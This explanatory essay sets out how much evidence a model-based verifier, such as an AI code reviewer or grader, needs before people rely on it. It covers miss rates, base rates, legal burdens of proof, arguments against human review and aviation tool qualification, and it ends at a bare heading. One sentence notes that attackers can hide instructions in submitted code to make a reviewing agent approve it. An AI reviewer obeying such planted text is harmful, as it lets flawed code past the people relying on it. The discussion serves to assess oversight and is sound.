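# Burden of Proof for AI Verification Methods: The Evidence a Model-Based Checker Needs Before It Is Trusted

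## What it means to say that a verifier works

A verifier is anything that examines finished work and either passes it or flags it as flawed. Editors, auditors and building inspectors do this job, and so do many computer programs. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, now also review code, grade mathematical answers, look for gaps in requirements documents and check whether the references in a scientific paper exist. The author, meaning whoever produced the work, is often a language model too. Developers commonly report that such checkers work, but this can mean several things, and evidence for one meaning often doesn't support another.

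### What a verifier compares the work with

Every verifier compares the work it checks with something. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of the automatic checkers that developers use to train language models, sorts verifiers by what they compare the work with. Four kinds are common.

A rule-based answer checker extracts the final answer from a response and compares it with a stored correct answer under fixed rules. These rules can reject correct answers. For example, a checker that compares strings of characters will reject "0.5" if the answer key has "1/2". In one audit that Gupta and Joshi cite, 38.5% of 226,000 rejected responses were correct.

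Test execution checks a program by running it on chosen inputs and comparing the results with the expected ones, so a pass covers only those inputs. When researchers gave HumanEval, a widely used set of programming exercises, 80 times as many tests, the pass rates of language models fell by as much as 28.9%.

A proof checker checks each step of a formal proof against the rules of a logic. In Lean, a programming language and proof assistant, a core program called the kernel accepts a proof only if it follows from the definitions, theorems and axioms that the user and the imported libraries declare. An accepted proof establishes the theorem for every case it covers, whereas a test suite checks only a few cases.

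The last kind is the model-based verifier, which relies on a language model's judgement. The model may be given a reference answer, a grading scheme or a prose description, or it may have only what it learned in training. Model-based verifiers can be used far more widely than the other kinds, since no fixed rule can decide whether a requirements document has left out a case. But nobody can work out their errors by reading a set of rules. One of the surveyed studies ran a rule-based checker and a language model on the same set of mathematics problems. The rule-based checker accepted none of the wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of the right ones. The language model accepted 33.6% of the wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of the right ones.

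Language models are not inherently lenient verifiers. In *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) gave 12 models pairs of hardware designs, one correct and one buggy, and asked for a verdict on each design separately. Eleven of the 12 passed at most 3.5% of the buggy designs, but they rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct ones. Gupta and Joshi conclude that whether a verifier tends to accept bad work or reject good work depends on what it checks and who built it. The kind of verifier alone does not determine this tendency, so it has to be measured.

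### Four outcomes and the rates they define

Work is either flawed or sound, and the verifier either flags it or passes it, which gives four outcomes. Suppose a team submits 1,000 code changes, 100 of them flawed, and the verifier flags 80 of the flawed changes and 45 of the 900 sound ones.

| | Flawed (100) | Sound (900) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier flags | 80 detections | 45 false alarms | 125 |
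| Verifier passes | 20 misses | 855 correct passes | 875 |

Suppose a verifier checks 1,000 items, 100 of them flawed, and flags 80 of the flawed items and 45 of the 900 sound ones. Its detection rate, the share of flawed items it flags, is 80%, and its miss rate is the remaining 20%. Its false-alarm rate, the share of sound items it flags, is 5%. The base rate is the share of all items that are flawed before any check. Here it is 10%, and it depends on the author and the difficulty of the task. The escape rate is the share of all items that are flawed and get through. It equals the base rate times the miss rate, which is 2%, or 20 of the 1,000 items.

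Papers use the names of these quantities inconsistently. Gupta and Joshi use "false positive" for a wrong answer that the checker accepts. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026), a benchmark for tools that look for invented citations, uses it for a genuine citation that the tool flags.

A user of the verifier mostly wants to know how far to believe a particular verdict. Suppose 100 of 1,000 changes are flawed, and the verifier flags 125 changes, 80 of them correctly. Then 64% of its flags are right, and 20 of the 875 changes that passed, about 2.3%, are flawed. If the author improves so that only 10 of the 1,000 changes are flawed, the same verifier flags 8 of those 10 along with about 50 of the 990 sound changes, so only about 14% of its flags are right.

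| | 100 flawed | 10 flawed | 10 flawed, verifier passes everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 80% | 80% | 0% |
| Flags that are right | 64% | about 14% | no flags |
| Passed changes that are flawed | 2.3% | 0.2% | 1% |
| Accuracy (share of verdicts that are right) | 93.5% | about 95% | 99% |

The verifier in the last column does nothing, yet it has the best accuracy of the three. Accuracy alone therefore doesn't show whether a verifier catches errors. The row above accuracy can mislead in a similar way. With a careful author, only 1% of the work the idle verifier passes is flawed, compared with 2.3% for the working verifier with a careless author, so a low rate of flaws in passed work may be due entirely to the author.

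The share of a citation checker's flags that are right depends on how common flawed citations are. In Kim and colleagues' main test set, more than half of the citations are flawed, and about 92% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's flags are right. They consider 2% a realistic rate of flawed citations at a conference. At that rate, with the same detection rate (48%) and false-alarm rate (5%), about 16% of the model's flags would be right, and no other independent tool in their comparison would do better.

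A high detection rate doesn't prove skill either. In *FinVerBench* (2026), a test of language models on financial statements, seven of fourteen complete runs flagged every statement, so their detection and false-alarm rates were both 100%. Subtracting the false-alarm rate from the detection rate is a simple way to guard against this. The difference, called the Youden index, is 0.75 for the verifier in the example and zero for a verifier that passes everything or flags everything.

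### Why a pass is harder to believe than a flag

Someone who doubts a verifier's flag can look at the alleged error. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) describes a search for software defects in which more than 80 AI agents endorsed a security vulnerability that did not exist. One test refuted the claim, regardless of how many agents had agreed, because the claim was specific enough to test.

A bare pass gives a reviewer nothing to start from. It means only that the verifier found nothing, and the only way to confirm it is to do the review again. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) examined how language models that audit code for vulnerabilities treat the reports of conventional analysis software. An auditor can refute an alarm by finding a safeguard in the code, but refuting an assurance requires establishing that a safeguard is absent. The models scrutinised the alarms and accepted the assurances. This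 was partly because assurances are harder to refute, but mostly because the models did not check them. When explicitly asked to test the assurances, a model refuted most of the false ones.

The same problem affects any error of omission. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) planted wrong entries and omissions in answer keys and had language models review the keys. The models detected the wrong entries six to seven times as often as the omissions. A reviewer can see a wrong entry on the page, but to notice an omission, the reviewer has to work out what the full list should have been.

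What a pass is worth is thus a matter of statistics, and the arithmetic is short. Among passed items, the ratio of flawed to sound is

odds after a pass = odds before the check × miss rate ÷ (1 − false-alarm rate).

In the example, the odds that a change is flawed are 1 to 9 before the check. The factor is 0.20 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.21, so the odds after a pass are about 1 to 43, matching the 20 flawed and 855 sound changes in the table. For a verifier that passes everything, the factor is 1, and a pass changes nothing. Without the miss rate, nobody can tell where a verifier lies between these two cases, however many of its flags have been confirmed. The miss rate is an estimate, with a margin of error that depends on the number of test cases. It also has to hold for the errors this particular author makes, which a verifier with the same blind spots may miss more often than other errors.

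One way round the problem is to supply evidence with each pass. *Certifying Algorithms*, by McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, describes programs that return a "witness" with every output, an easily checked proof that the output is correct. For example, a program that computes the greatest common divisor *g* of two numbers *a* and *b* can also return integers *x* and *y* such that *g* = *xa* + *yb*. Anyone can prove the answer correct by checking that the equation holds and that *g* divides both numbers. A formal proof is also a witness. But most of the work people give to model-based verifiers has no short witness. For instance, a reviewer cannot attach anything to an approved code change that would prove the reviewer missed nothing.

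### "It found real errors", "it finds most errors", "what it passes is safe to use"

These three statements sound like stronger and weaker versions of one claim, but they need different evidence.

A verifier can find real errors and still miss many others. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that the company's reviewing tool had findings on 84% of code changes longer than 1,000 lines, with an average of 7.5 findings, and that its engineers marked fewer than 1% of all findings as incorrect. This is good evidence that the findings are worth reading, but it does not show how many errors the tool missed, because a verifier that reported only the most blatant error in every ten could have an equally low rate of incorrect findings. A correct flag may also rest on a wrong reason. Mahmud found that 94% of the models' correct flags identified the actual defect, but the weakest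 model, Llama 3.3 70B, flagged 74% of the buggy designs and correctly explained only 41%.

To show that a verifier finds most errors, one must measure its detection rate on a set of items that someone has labelled as flawed or sound by other means. These reference labels can also be wrong. Mahmud took the labels from simulation, then inspected suspicious cases by hand and found that six of the 120 "buggy" designs had no logic error. Those six accounted for half of the models' apparent misses.

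Whether passed work is safe to use depends not only on the verifier but also on the base rate of flaws, the harm a flaw would do and the chance that something else would catch it. Some companies already act on a pass alone. Intercom's *AI is approving our pull requests* reports that the software company approves over 19% of its code changes with no human reviewer. Intercom argues that this is safe partly because changes are small, reach users within minutes and are easy to reverse. At Vercel, which hosts web applications, an AI agent rates the risk of each change and approves the low-risk ones. The company sensibly validated these ratings against its own assessment of risk, but a rating of how much damage a change could do does not show that the change has no flaw. Anthropic's tool supports human reviewers and does not approve changes, InfoQ (2026) reports. For that use, much of the evidence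 needed is about the tool's flags.

### Meeting the specification and having the right specification

All of this assumes that everyone knows what counts as a flaw. Engineers have long separated two questions, which lecture slides from UC Irvine quote from a 1984 article by the software engineer Barry Boehm: "Am I building the product right?" and "Am I building the right product?" The first is whether the work meets its specification, the written statement of what it should do. The second is whether the specification captures the requirement, meaning what people need.

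NASA's guidance on validating requirements, *SWE-055*, describes how the Mars Climate Orbiter was lost. Ground software supplied data in English units, as its requirements stated, but the interface documents called for metric units. The software would have passed a check against its requirements.

Proof checkers show the difference most clearly because they are the most reliable verifiers within their domain. Tan (2026) notes in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* that a verifier can be entirely sound with respect to a formal statement that omits part of the requirement. Lean's manual likewise distinguishes whether a theorem has a valid proof from what the theorem means, and even its strictest checking procedure assumes that a person has stated the theorem correctly. Automated help with stating theorems correctly is so far limited. The language models tested in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*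 (2026) found most of the mismatches between informal mathematical problems and their formal versions, but they raised so many false alarms that people still had to sort through the results.

A test suite used as a specification can accept bad code and reject good code. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked maintainers of three open-source projects to review 296 AI-written changes, most of which had passed the automatic tests. The changes came from models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that had passed, even after METR adjusted for their rejection of about a third of the human-written changes that the projects had actually accepted. Their reasons ranged from poor style to failure to fix the reported problem, so only some of the rejections suggest that the code was incorrect. OpenAI describes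 how tests that programmers wrote for one particular change can be too strict and fail other valid solutions.

A better verifier does not fix a faulty specification. In one study in Gupta and Joshi's survey, developers trained a model on medical questions, using a strong language model to grade its answers against a fixed list of criteria. Judges that compared the answers without the list still preferred the untrained model on 78.4% of the questions.

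Detection rates have the same problem, because they depend on what counts as an error. Kim and colleagues found this with citations that name a real paper but give the wrong conference or year. A two-stage combination of a rule-based tool and a language model does better if these citations count as errors, but the rule-based tool alone does better if flagging them counts as a false positive. The conferences that screen for invented citations have not agreed on which definition to use.

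## Who should have to show that the verifier works

Measuring a verifier's miss rate takes work. People who want to use the verifier and people who criticize it can each say that the other side should do it. If neither side does, the burden of proof determines whether the verifier is trusted.

### How courts divide the burden

Common-law courts distinguish several burdens of proof, which Prakken and Sartor explain with a murder trial in *A Logical Analysis of Burdens of Proof*. The burden of production is the duty to offer enough evidence for the court to consider a point at all. The prosecution carries it for the killing and the intent, and the accused carries it for self-defence. The burden of persuasion determines who loses if the court is still in doubt once all the evidence is in. The prosecution carries it throughout, so once the accused has offered some evidence of self-defence, the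 prosecution must convince the court that the killing was not in self-defence.

There is also a tactical burden, which no rule assigns. It lies with whichever side would probably lose if the evidence stopped now. If the accused offers good evidence of self-defence, the tactical burden falls on the prosecution. If the prosecution then finds a witness who contradicts the story, it passes to the accused. The tactical burden can shift any number of times, but the burden of persuasion stays where the law put it.

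The standard of proof is how convinced the court has to be. To meet the burden of persuasion, a party must prove its case beyond reasonable doubt in a criminal trial and show that it is more probable than not in a civil one. The standard for the burden of production is much lower, and some courts require only a "scintilla of evidence".

Suppose a company wants a model to approve code changes without a human reviewer, and the company bears the burden of persuasion. The company reports that the model caught 190 of 200 planted errors. This meets the burden of production, so the doubters now lose unless they answer. They point out that the planted errors were simpler than the ones the company's programmers make. The company then has to respond, perhaps by testing the model on errors from its own incident records. If the two sides end up evenly matched, the company does not get approval.

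### Who carries the burden outside court

No law assigns the burden of proof in an engineering meeting. The popular rule that it falls on whoever makes the positive claim doesn't settle the question, because anyone can turn a positive claim into a negative one, as Pigliucci and Boudry (2013) point out in *Prove it! The Burden of Proof Game in Science vs. Pseudoscience Disputes*. For example, "this verifier catches most errors" can be reworded as "this verifier does not miss many errors" without changing the claim.

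They propose two other grounds for assigning the burden of proof. An evidential burden falls on the side whose claim is less plausible given what experts already know. A prudential burden falls on the side whose proposal risks the more harmful of two possible mistakes. Plausibility still matters here, because guarding against every imaginable harm would stop people from doing anything.

Dare and Kingsbury (2008), in *Putting the Burden of Proof in Its Place*, are more sceptical of unequal burdens. They argue that in an inquiry that aims at the truth, both sides normally owe reasons, and favouring one side from the outset does damage. Their example is the bacterial theory of stomach ulcers. Two gastroenterologists began reporting evidence for it in 1983, but the medical consensus treated excess acid as the default explanation. The US National Institutes of Health did not endorse antibiotics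 as the standard treatment until 1994.

Safety is one of their exceptions. If a householder offers a handyman a ladder and the handyman asks whether it is safe, the householder has to show that it is, because avoiding a fall matters more than settling the truth about the ladder. In such cases they put the burden on "views reliance on which would put others at risk".

This distinction is useful for verifiers. A researcher who asks how many errors a model catches should presume nothing either way. A critic who publishes a claim that model-based verifiers do not work should support it with measurements, just as an enthusiast should. A manager deciding whether to let a model approve changes is in the householder's position.

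### "No one has shown that it misses errors"

Philosophers call this an argument from ignorance, and textbooks list it as a fallacy. Oaksford and Hahn (2004) argue in *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance* that the textbook examples are "not unsound but simply weak". "This drug is safe, because no one has found any side effects" can be a good argument, depending on how many people have looked and how carefully.

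Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir (2005), in *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?*, calculate how strong the evidence is when a search finds nothing, using the same arithmetic that gives the value of a verifier's pass. The less often the search would miss a real problem, the stronger the evidence that there is none.

Suppose a verifier has a 50% chance of having a serious weakness, and people would wrongly report a weakness in a sound verifier 5% of the time, whether or not they test it. If a careful test would expose a real weakness 90% of the time, a clean result raises the probability that the verifier is sound from 50% to about 90%. If nobody has tested it, and a real weakness would come to light by chance only 10% of the time, the absence of complaints raises that probability to only about 51%.

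For verifiers, the second case is the usual one. A missed error looks like any other passed work until it causes trouble, and by then people may blame the programmer and forget that a verifier approved the change. Confirming the errors a verifier flags does not show how many it missed. *To Err Is Human* (2025) reports that experts confirmed 263 of the 316 potential mistakes an AI checker flagged in 60 published AI papers, but it acknowledges that the checker can also miss real ones.

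The reverse argument, "No one has shown that it catches errors, so it doesn't", is equally weak if nobody has tested the verifier. Critics also should not set a burden that no one could meet. CAUL OER Collective's textbook *The Burden of Proof and Arguments from Ignorance* puts the burden on those who call a thing safe, but warns that nobody can conclusively prove that a ten-year-old medicine has no long-term side effects. Likewise, nobody can prove that a verifier never misses an error, but a proposer can show that the verifier's miss rate on a particular kind of work is probably below a stated figure.

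### Why the burden falls on whoever relies on the verifier

A company that wants a model to approve its code changes has the history of those changes, the incident reports and the ability to run the verifier as often as it likes. An outside critic usually has none of these. The company also saves its reviewers' time, while its customers bear much of the harm from an outage or a data leak. It therefore has little reason to look for flaws the verifier misses unless its permission to use the verifier depends on the results.

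The same dispute has arisen over whether AI models themselves are dangerous. *Shifting the burden of proof*, a Substack essay, criticises the assumption that a model is safe unless outside evaluators find evidence of danger. It argues that developers should carry the burden because the possible harms far exceed the benefits of moving faster, tests may fail to detect the dangers, and developers have more resources and better access than auditors. Its example is US drug approval, where the manufacturer runs the trials and the regulator reviews them. The first argument is weaker for most verifiers, since a missed bug in a billing system, for example, would not be catastrophic for humanity. The arguments about undetected failures and unequal access apply in full.

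Access to the data is a reason to make a party produce evidence, while exposing other people to harm is a reason to give a party the burden of persuasion, so that it loses if doubt remains. These burdens can fall on different parties when a company buys its verifier from a vendor, because the vendor knows how the verifier performs on average, while the buyer knows what errors its own programmers make. Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026), in *The Open-Box Fallacy*, argue that permission should attach to a particular use of a model, with a named party responsible for it, because a model's ability can vary sharply between similar tasks. On that view, the buyer should ask for the vendor's data but cannot transfer the burden of persuasion to the vendor.

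Courts have begun to place a similar duty on those who rely on AI. *GauntletScore* (2026), a paper on automatic fact-checking, reports that a public database listed 2,292 court cases with fabricated or suspect AI content by November 2026. In September, a US federal appeals court, the Tenth Circuit, proposed that a human must verify the authorities, quotations and citations in any filing prepared with generative AI. Under this proposal, a lawyer could not skip the check because nobody had shown the tool to be unreliable.

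### How sure is sure enough

The standard of proof can come from the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let *p* be the probability, on the evidence so far, that a verifier is good enough for a given use. Let *L* be the loss from trusting a bad verifier and *G* the gain forgone by rejecting a good one. Relying on the verifier has an expected loss of (1 − *p*) × *L*, and rejecting it has an expected loss of *p* × *G*. Relying on it is the better choice when

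*p* × *G* > (1 − *p*) × *L*, which is the same as *p* > *L* ÷ (*L* + *G*).

Suppose a good verifier would save a company $100,000 a year and a bad one would cost it and its customers $2 million. *L* is then twenty times *G*, and the threshold is 20/21, or about 95%. The threshold would be 50% if *L* and *G* were equal, and 99% if *L* were a hundred times *G*.

Legal theorists derived this rule for trials. Koppl (2018) takes it from John Kaplan, who argued in a 1968 article that a court should convict only if the expected costs of acquittal exceed the expected benefits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* calculates a threshold of 0.9 if convicting an innocent person is nine times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, and of 0.5, the usual reading of the civil standard, if the errors are equally bad. *Bayesian Decision Theory Can Guide Legal Factfinding* (Günther 2026)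 defends a version in which judges minimise the expected "justice costs".

The rule suits verifiers better than it suits many trials. *Burden of Proof* (Kaplow, 2012) shows that a verdict on past conduct also affects how people behave beforehand, which makes the right threshold harder to calculate. When an authority decides whether to permit something in future, the harms, benefits and base rates determine the threshold more directly. Kaplow notes that a driving examiner should demand different degrees of certainty for an ordinary licence and for a licence to carry hazardous substances. Whether a verifier may approve work is the same kind of decision.

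The threshold depends on the ratio of *L* to *G*, so high stakes alone do not raise it, as Kaplow also observes. A verifier for pacemaker software, for example, could do great harm if it is bad but prevent great harm if it is good. *L* depends heavily on whether anything else would catch an error the verifier misses, so the evidence required should rise with reliance on the verifier.

False alarms can also be the more harmful error. Language models that check published papers find real mistakes but also raise many false alarms, and a wrongly rejected proof wastes an expert's time or harms an author. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) describes a verifier for this situation. It rejects a solution only when a separate validation step confirms an error it has flagged, and it is designed with an explicit limit on false rejections. Here *L* is mainly the harm from wrong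 flags, and the proposer should have to show a low false-alarm rate.

The threshold is how sure the company must be that the verifier's detection rate is high enough, not the detection rate itself. If a good test suite would find most of what the verifier misses, a detection rate of 70% might be good enough, and a 95% threshold would require the company to be 95% sure that the rate is at least 70%.

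The threshold also differs from the error rate of a test. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) gives a rule for accepting a model's claim after a series of checks. Each passed check multiplies a running score by 1/*q*, where *q* is an upper limit on the chance that a false claim passes that check. The reviewer accepts the claim once the score reaches 1/*δ* and rejects it after any failed check. With *q* at 0.5 and *δ* at 0.05, the score must reach 20, which takes five passes.

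This rule accepts a false claim at most 5% of the time, but more than 5% of the claims it accepts may be false. Suppose a company applied it to 100 proposed verifiers, only ten of them good enough, and accepted all ten along with 5% of the rest. It would accept about 4.5 verifiers that weren't good enough, or about 31% of all those it accepted.

Lawyers have a standard objection to deciding cases by probability alone. In one version, 99 of 100 prisoners in a yard attack a guard, and nothing is known about who held back. Any prisoner picked at random is 99% likely to be guilty, yet most people would not convict on that figure. One response, which the Stanford Encyclopedia attributes to Nance, is that the evidence should also be reasonably complete, including whatever a conscientious investigation would have found. This seems right for verifiers too. A company that could have tested a verifier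 on its own code but offers only a vendor's average has not met its burden, even if the average is excellent.

Companies will rarely know *p*, *L* or *G* precisely. The formula is still useful because it separates disagreements about the evidence from disagreements about the costs.

### The case against human review

Martin Monperrus, a software researcher at KTH in Stockholm, would put the burden on the other side. In *The End of Code Review* (2026), he argues that coding agents, language models that can read files, run programs and repair their own mistakes, have made routine human review redundant. Review has four recognised goals: finding defects, enforcing style, spreading knowledge within a team and keeping everyone aware of how the code is changing. He argues that agents can meet all of them at lower cost. They can read the whole file, the tests and the history of every function, while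 a person reads only the changed lines, and they do not get tired. They can also write explanations and update documentation whenever the code changes.

His second claim is that having agents write code and people review it is a dead end. An agent can produce hundreds of plausible lines with subtle errors, and a reviewer who sees that the code looks right and passes the tests will tend to approve it without much scrutiny. Agents also write faster than people can read, so review becomes a bottleneck, and each review gets more superficial as the queue grows.

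Third, Monperrus believes that human review of routine changes already takes more time than it is worth. Developers in large organisations spend 10–15% of their working hours on review, and changes can wait more than a day for feedback. As agents catch more defects, human reviewers have fewer left to find, but their reviews take just as long. He would keep human approval for high-risk changes, new architecture and regulated code, where a named person must be legally accountable.

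Most of his evidence is about writing code. His main example is SWE-bench, a benchmark of real problems reported to open-source Python projects. Agents went from solving under 2% of them to over 70% in about two years. A patch counts as a solution if it passes the project's tests, but project maintainers told METR that they would reject about half of such patches. Models have improved further since, and a model that writes better code probably reviews it better too. But finding an error in someone else's patch is a separate task, and a score for writing patches doesn't measure how often a model misses errors when reviewing them.

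He relies mainly on two papers, from 2022 and 2023, for his claims about reviewing itself. He cites them as finding that models write comments comparable in quality to those of trained reviewers and detect the same categories of defect. Neither finding shows what the models missed, and he gives no miss rate for any reviewer, human or AI.

The comparison with human reviewers also fits poorly with the rest of his case. He cites a study of Microsoft for the conclusion that code reviews "do not find bugs", meaning deep errors of logic. If so, an agent that reviews as well as a person may miss them too.

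Monperrus concedes that a model may silently approve a change where an unsure human reviewer would usually speak up. He proposes running several independent agents, requiring them to agree before approval, and training them to report how confident they are. He also concedes that a model may overlook the very flaws it tends to write, and proposes specialised security models as reviewers for that case. These designs are reasonable, but whether they work depends on how often the agents fail together, which he does not measure. An attacker can also hide instructions in submitted code that persuade a reviewing agent to approve it, a weakness he regards as unsolved.

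His strongest point still holds. *L*, the loss from trusting a bad verifier, is measured against what would otherwise have happened. If human reviewers approve nearly everything an agent writes, replacing them with a poor verifier loses little, and the threshold drops. The human miss rate therefore matters as much as the model's. Showing that human review is weak would lower the standard a verifier has to meet, but it would not show that the verifier catches errors.

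### Is it unfair to ask more of machines?

Monperrus's complaint resembles a wider one from Zerilli and colleagues, who argue, as Konrad and colleagues summarise them, that people demand more transparency from algorithms than from human decision-makers. Patients don't expect surgeons to explain how their own brains work, for example. Similarly, a company seems to apply a double standard when it requires a measured miss rate for a model but lets any colleague approve a code change without ever having measured what that colleague misses.

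Konrad and colleagues agree that an explanation of a model's inner workings should not be a condition for using it, but they point out that societies do not trust surgeons blindly. Surgeons train, sit examinations and practise under supervision, and afterwards they face monitoring, liability and the possible loss of their licence. AI often lacks comparable arrangements. In one review they cite, only 9% of the documents for AI medical devices approved in the United States included a study that would follow the device's performance after its release.

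There are also reasons to test a model more thoroughly than a person. A medical exam provides evidence about related skills it doesn't test, because human abilities tend to go together. Model abilities are less even. In a field experiment with consultants, AI assistance improved work on many tasks, but consultants who used it on one complex task were 19 percentage points less likely to reach a correct answer. Also, when a company gives all its reviews to one model, a blind spot in that model affects every change, while a careless colleague affects only some of them.

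The double-standard argument is therefore a good objection to demanding explanations, but a weak one to demanding miss rates. It does give the company a reason to measure its human reviewers' miss rates as well.

### Compared with what?

"Good enough" can mean several things, and the choice affects who has to prove what. An absolute test requires a fixed level of performance, such as catching 90% of flawed changes. A "no worse" test requires the verifier to catch at least as many errors as the current process. An added-value test requires the current process to catch more errors with the verifier than without it.

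Imagine 100 flawed changes, of which the human reviewers catch 60, and two verifiers that the company might adopt.

| | Verifier A | Verifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed changes it catches | 65 | 40 |
| Of these, also caught by the humans | 55 | 10 |
| Caught by humans and verifier together | 70 | 90 |
| Catches 90 on its own | no | no |
| No worse than the humans | yes | no |
| Errors added to what the humans catch | 10 | 30 |

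Verifier A could replace the human reviewers under the "no worse" test, but Verifier B could not. Verifier B is far more useful as an addition to the human reviewers, because it finds errors that people miss. Together, the humans and Verifier B would even pass the absolute test, if the humans kept reviewing as carefully as before. Evidence that a verifier helps a company's reviewers therefore does not justify replacing them with it.

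Under an absolute test, the proposer carries the whole burden. The verifier gets no credit for being better than the present process. This protects third parties when there is a level of harm they should not have to accept. The weakness is that a company may reject a verifier that catches 85% of errors and keep reviewers who catch 60%. To be consistent, it would have to hold its reviewers to the same test.

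Under the "no worse" test, the proposer still has to make the case for the verifier, but the evidence has to cover both the verifier and the present process. The people who run the present process hold the records of what it misses, so they should have to produce them. Otherwise they could block every proposal by declining to measure their own process. The baseline also needs to be current, because reviewers who did well when colleagues wrote the code may do worse when agents produce several times as much of it.

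The proposer has the least to prove under the added-value test, where it must show only that the extra errors caught are worth the false alarms. *L* is small as long as the verifier's approval doesn't replace any existing check. Once the proposer has shown a benefit, the tactical burden passes to anyone who objects, for example by arguing that people review less carefully when they know a model will check their work. If the company later wants to remove the human reviewers, it is making a new claim and takes up the burden again. It will then need the reviewers' detection rate, because without it the company can show neither that the verifier is as good as the reviewers nor that the reviewers are safer.

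## How safety-critical software accepts human reviewers and tools

Companies that make software for aircraft and cars have used human reviewers and automatic checkers for decades, under standards that determine when their findings can count as evidence. A reviewer needs suitable training, a procedure to follow and some independence from the author. A tool whose verdict replaces someone's work needs tool qualification, a formal process to show that it does what the company relies on it to do. Model-based verifiers are tools that do the work of reviewers, and neither set of conditions fits them well.

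### What human reviewers have to show

The main standard for aircraft software is DO-178C, which the US standards organisation RTCA and its European counterpart EUROCAE completed in 2011. FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), guidance from the US aviation regulator, describes DO-178C as an acceptable way, but not the only way, to show compliance with the regulations. The applicant, the company seeking approval for an aircraft or a part of one, may choose another method but usually follows DO-178C.

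DO-178C sorts software into five levels by the worst effect a failure could have, from level A, where a failure could destroy the aircraft, to level E, where it has no effect on safety. Level A software must meet 71 objectives, such as showing that the source code follows the company's coding standards. For 30 of them, the check must be independent, meaning that someone other than the author does it. Level D software must meet only 26 objectives, two of them with independence. The standard's definition of independence also allows a tool to do the check instead of a second person.

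Companies meet many of these objectives by review or by analysis. According to AdaCore, which makes programming tools for safety-critical software, analyses provide repeatable evidence that something is correct, while reviews provide a qualitative assessment. A reviewer typically works through a checklist and leaves a record. Zietsman (2026), in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness*, lists five kinds of evidence under DO-178C: review records, analyses, tests, process evidence, and traceability data, which link each requirement to its code and tests. A record has to support the objective that the company cites it for, and it has to hold up when someone who did not produce it examines it.

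Other standards add conditions on the people who do the work. ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, requires organisations to ensure that people doing safety work have the right skills and qualifications. IEEE 1012, a general standard for verification and validation, divides independence into three parts. Reviewers are technically independent if they took no part in the development and form their own understanding of the problem. They are managerially independent if they answer to a different part of the organisation and choose for themselves what to examine and how. They are financially independent if the developers do not control their budget, and so cannot end an unwelcome investigation by withdrawing its funding.

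None of these standards requires a company to measure what share of errors its reviewers catch. A company could pass every audit with reviewers who miss most defects, as long as they were qualified and independent, followed the procedure, and recorded that they did.

No single review has to be dependable, because DO-178C requires several overlapping checks, which Pothon (2013), in *DO-330/ED-215*, calls verification filters. But the standard doesn't state why these filters are sufficient together. In *Explicate '78*, NASA researchers Holloway and Graydon (2018) tried to write out the argument that DO-178C implies for the safety of software developed under it. They observed that the "warrants", the reasons why evidence supports a conclusion, were difficult to discern.

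### When a tool needs qualification

DO-330 is the companion document for tools. Pothon explains that the committee behind it wanted to encourage automation because tools can be more reliable than people at some kinds of analysis. The condition was that a tool should be at least as dependable as the manual process it replaces. Unusually for such a comparison, nobody has to measure the manual process.

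*Tool Qualification Impacts* (2020), an unofficial paper from a users' group called the Forum for Aeronautical Software, gives the steps for deciding whether a tool needs qualification. A company first considers whether it is using the tool to show that it has met an objective. If it isn't, the tool needs no qualification. For example, an engineer may run any bug finder as long as the required review still takes place.

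If the tool does help to meet an objective, the next question is whether anyone independently verifies its output. For a tool that could put an error into the product, such as a code generator, checking the output is enough. Compilers don't need qualification because the company tests the compiled software anyway. For a tool that cannot insert errors but could fail to detect them, the independent check must also confirm the activity that the tool eliminates, reduces or automates. Without the required check, the company has to qualify the tool.

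The stricter condition makes sense because only a second review can confirm a pass. A company that uses this exemption for a model-based verifier therefore saves no labour on work the verifier passes.

When a tool does need qualification, the amount of evidence required depends on the software level and on how the company uses the tool. The five tool qualification levels run from TQL-1, the most demanding, to TQL-5. The *DO 330 Test Tool Qualification Technical Briefing*, from the testing-tool vendor LDRA, lists the three criteria for classifying tool use and the levels that result.

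| Criterion | Use of the tool | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Its output becomes part of the software, so it could insert an error | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| 2 | It could fail to detect an error, and the company uses its output to drop or reduce other checks, or development steps that affect the software | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| 3 | It could fail to detect an error, and the company uses its output for nothing further | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

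Most tools fall under TQL-5, which has 14 objectives, compared with 76 for TQL-1. TQL-5 treats the tool as a black box, so the company doesn't need documents on how it was built. The company writes down what the tool must do for the project, installs it where the engineers will use it, and checks that it does those things there.

The same tool can fall under criterion 2 or criterion 3, depending on how its results are used. For example, a company might use a program to prove that no calculation in its software can exceed the range of numbers the computer can store. If the company claims only that, criterion 3 applies. If it also uses the proof to justify skipping some of its tests, criterion 2 applies, because the company has removed one of the filters. Pothon notes that this treats the removed filter as useless, on the ground that the tool would already have found anything the filter could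 find.

For software at levels A and B, a criterion 2 tool needs TQL-4. The tool's developer must supply requirements that describe everything the tool does, along with some detail of its architecture, and someone must verify that the tool meets those requirements. If these documents do not exist, the company using the tool may still qualify it at TQL-5, but the company can then claim credit only for what the tool checks directly and must keep doing the other checks. The evidence required therefore rises with reliance on the tool, which seems right given the consequences of the two possible mistakes.

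### Why a language model fits this process badly

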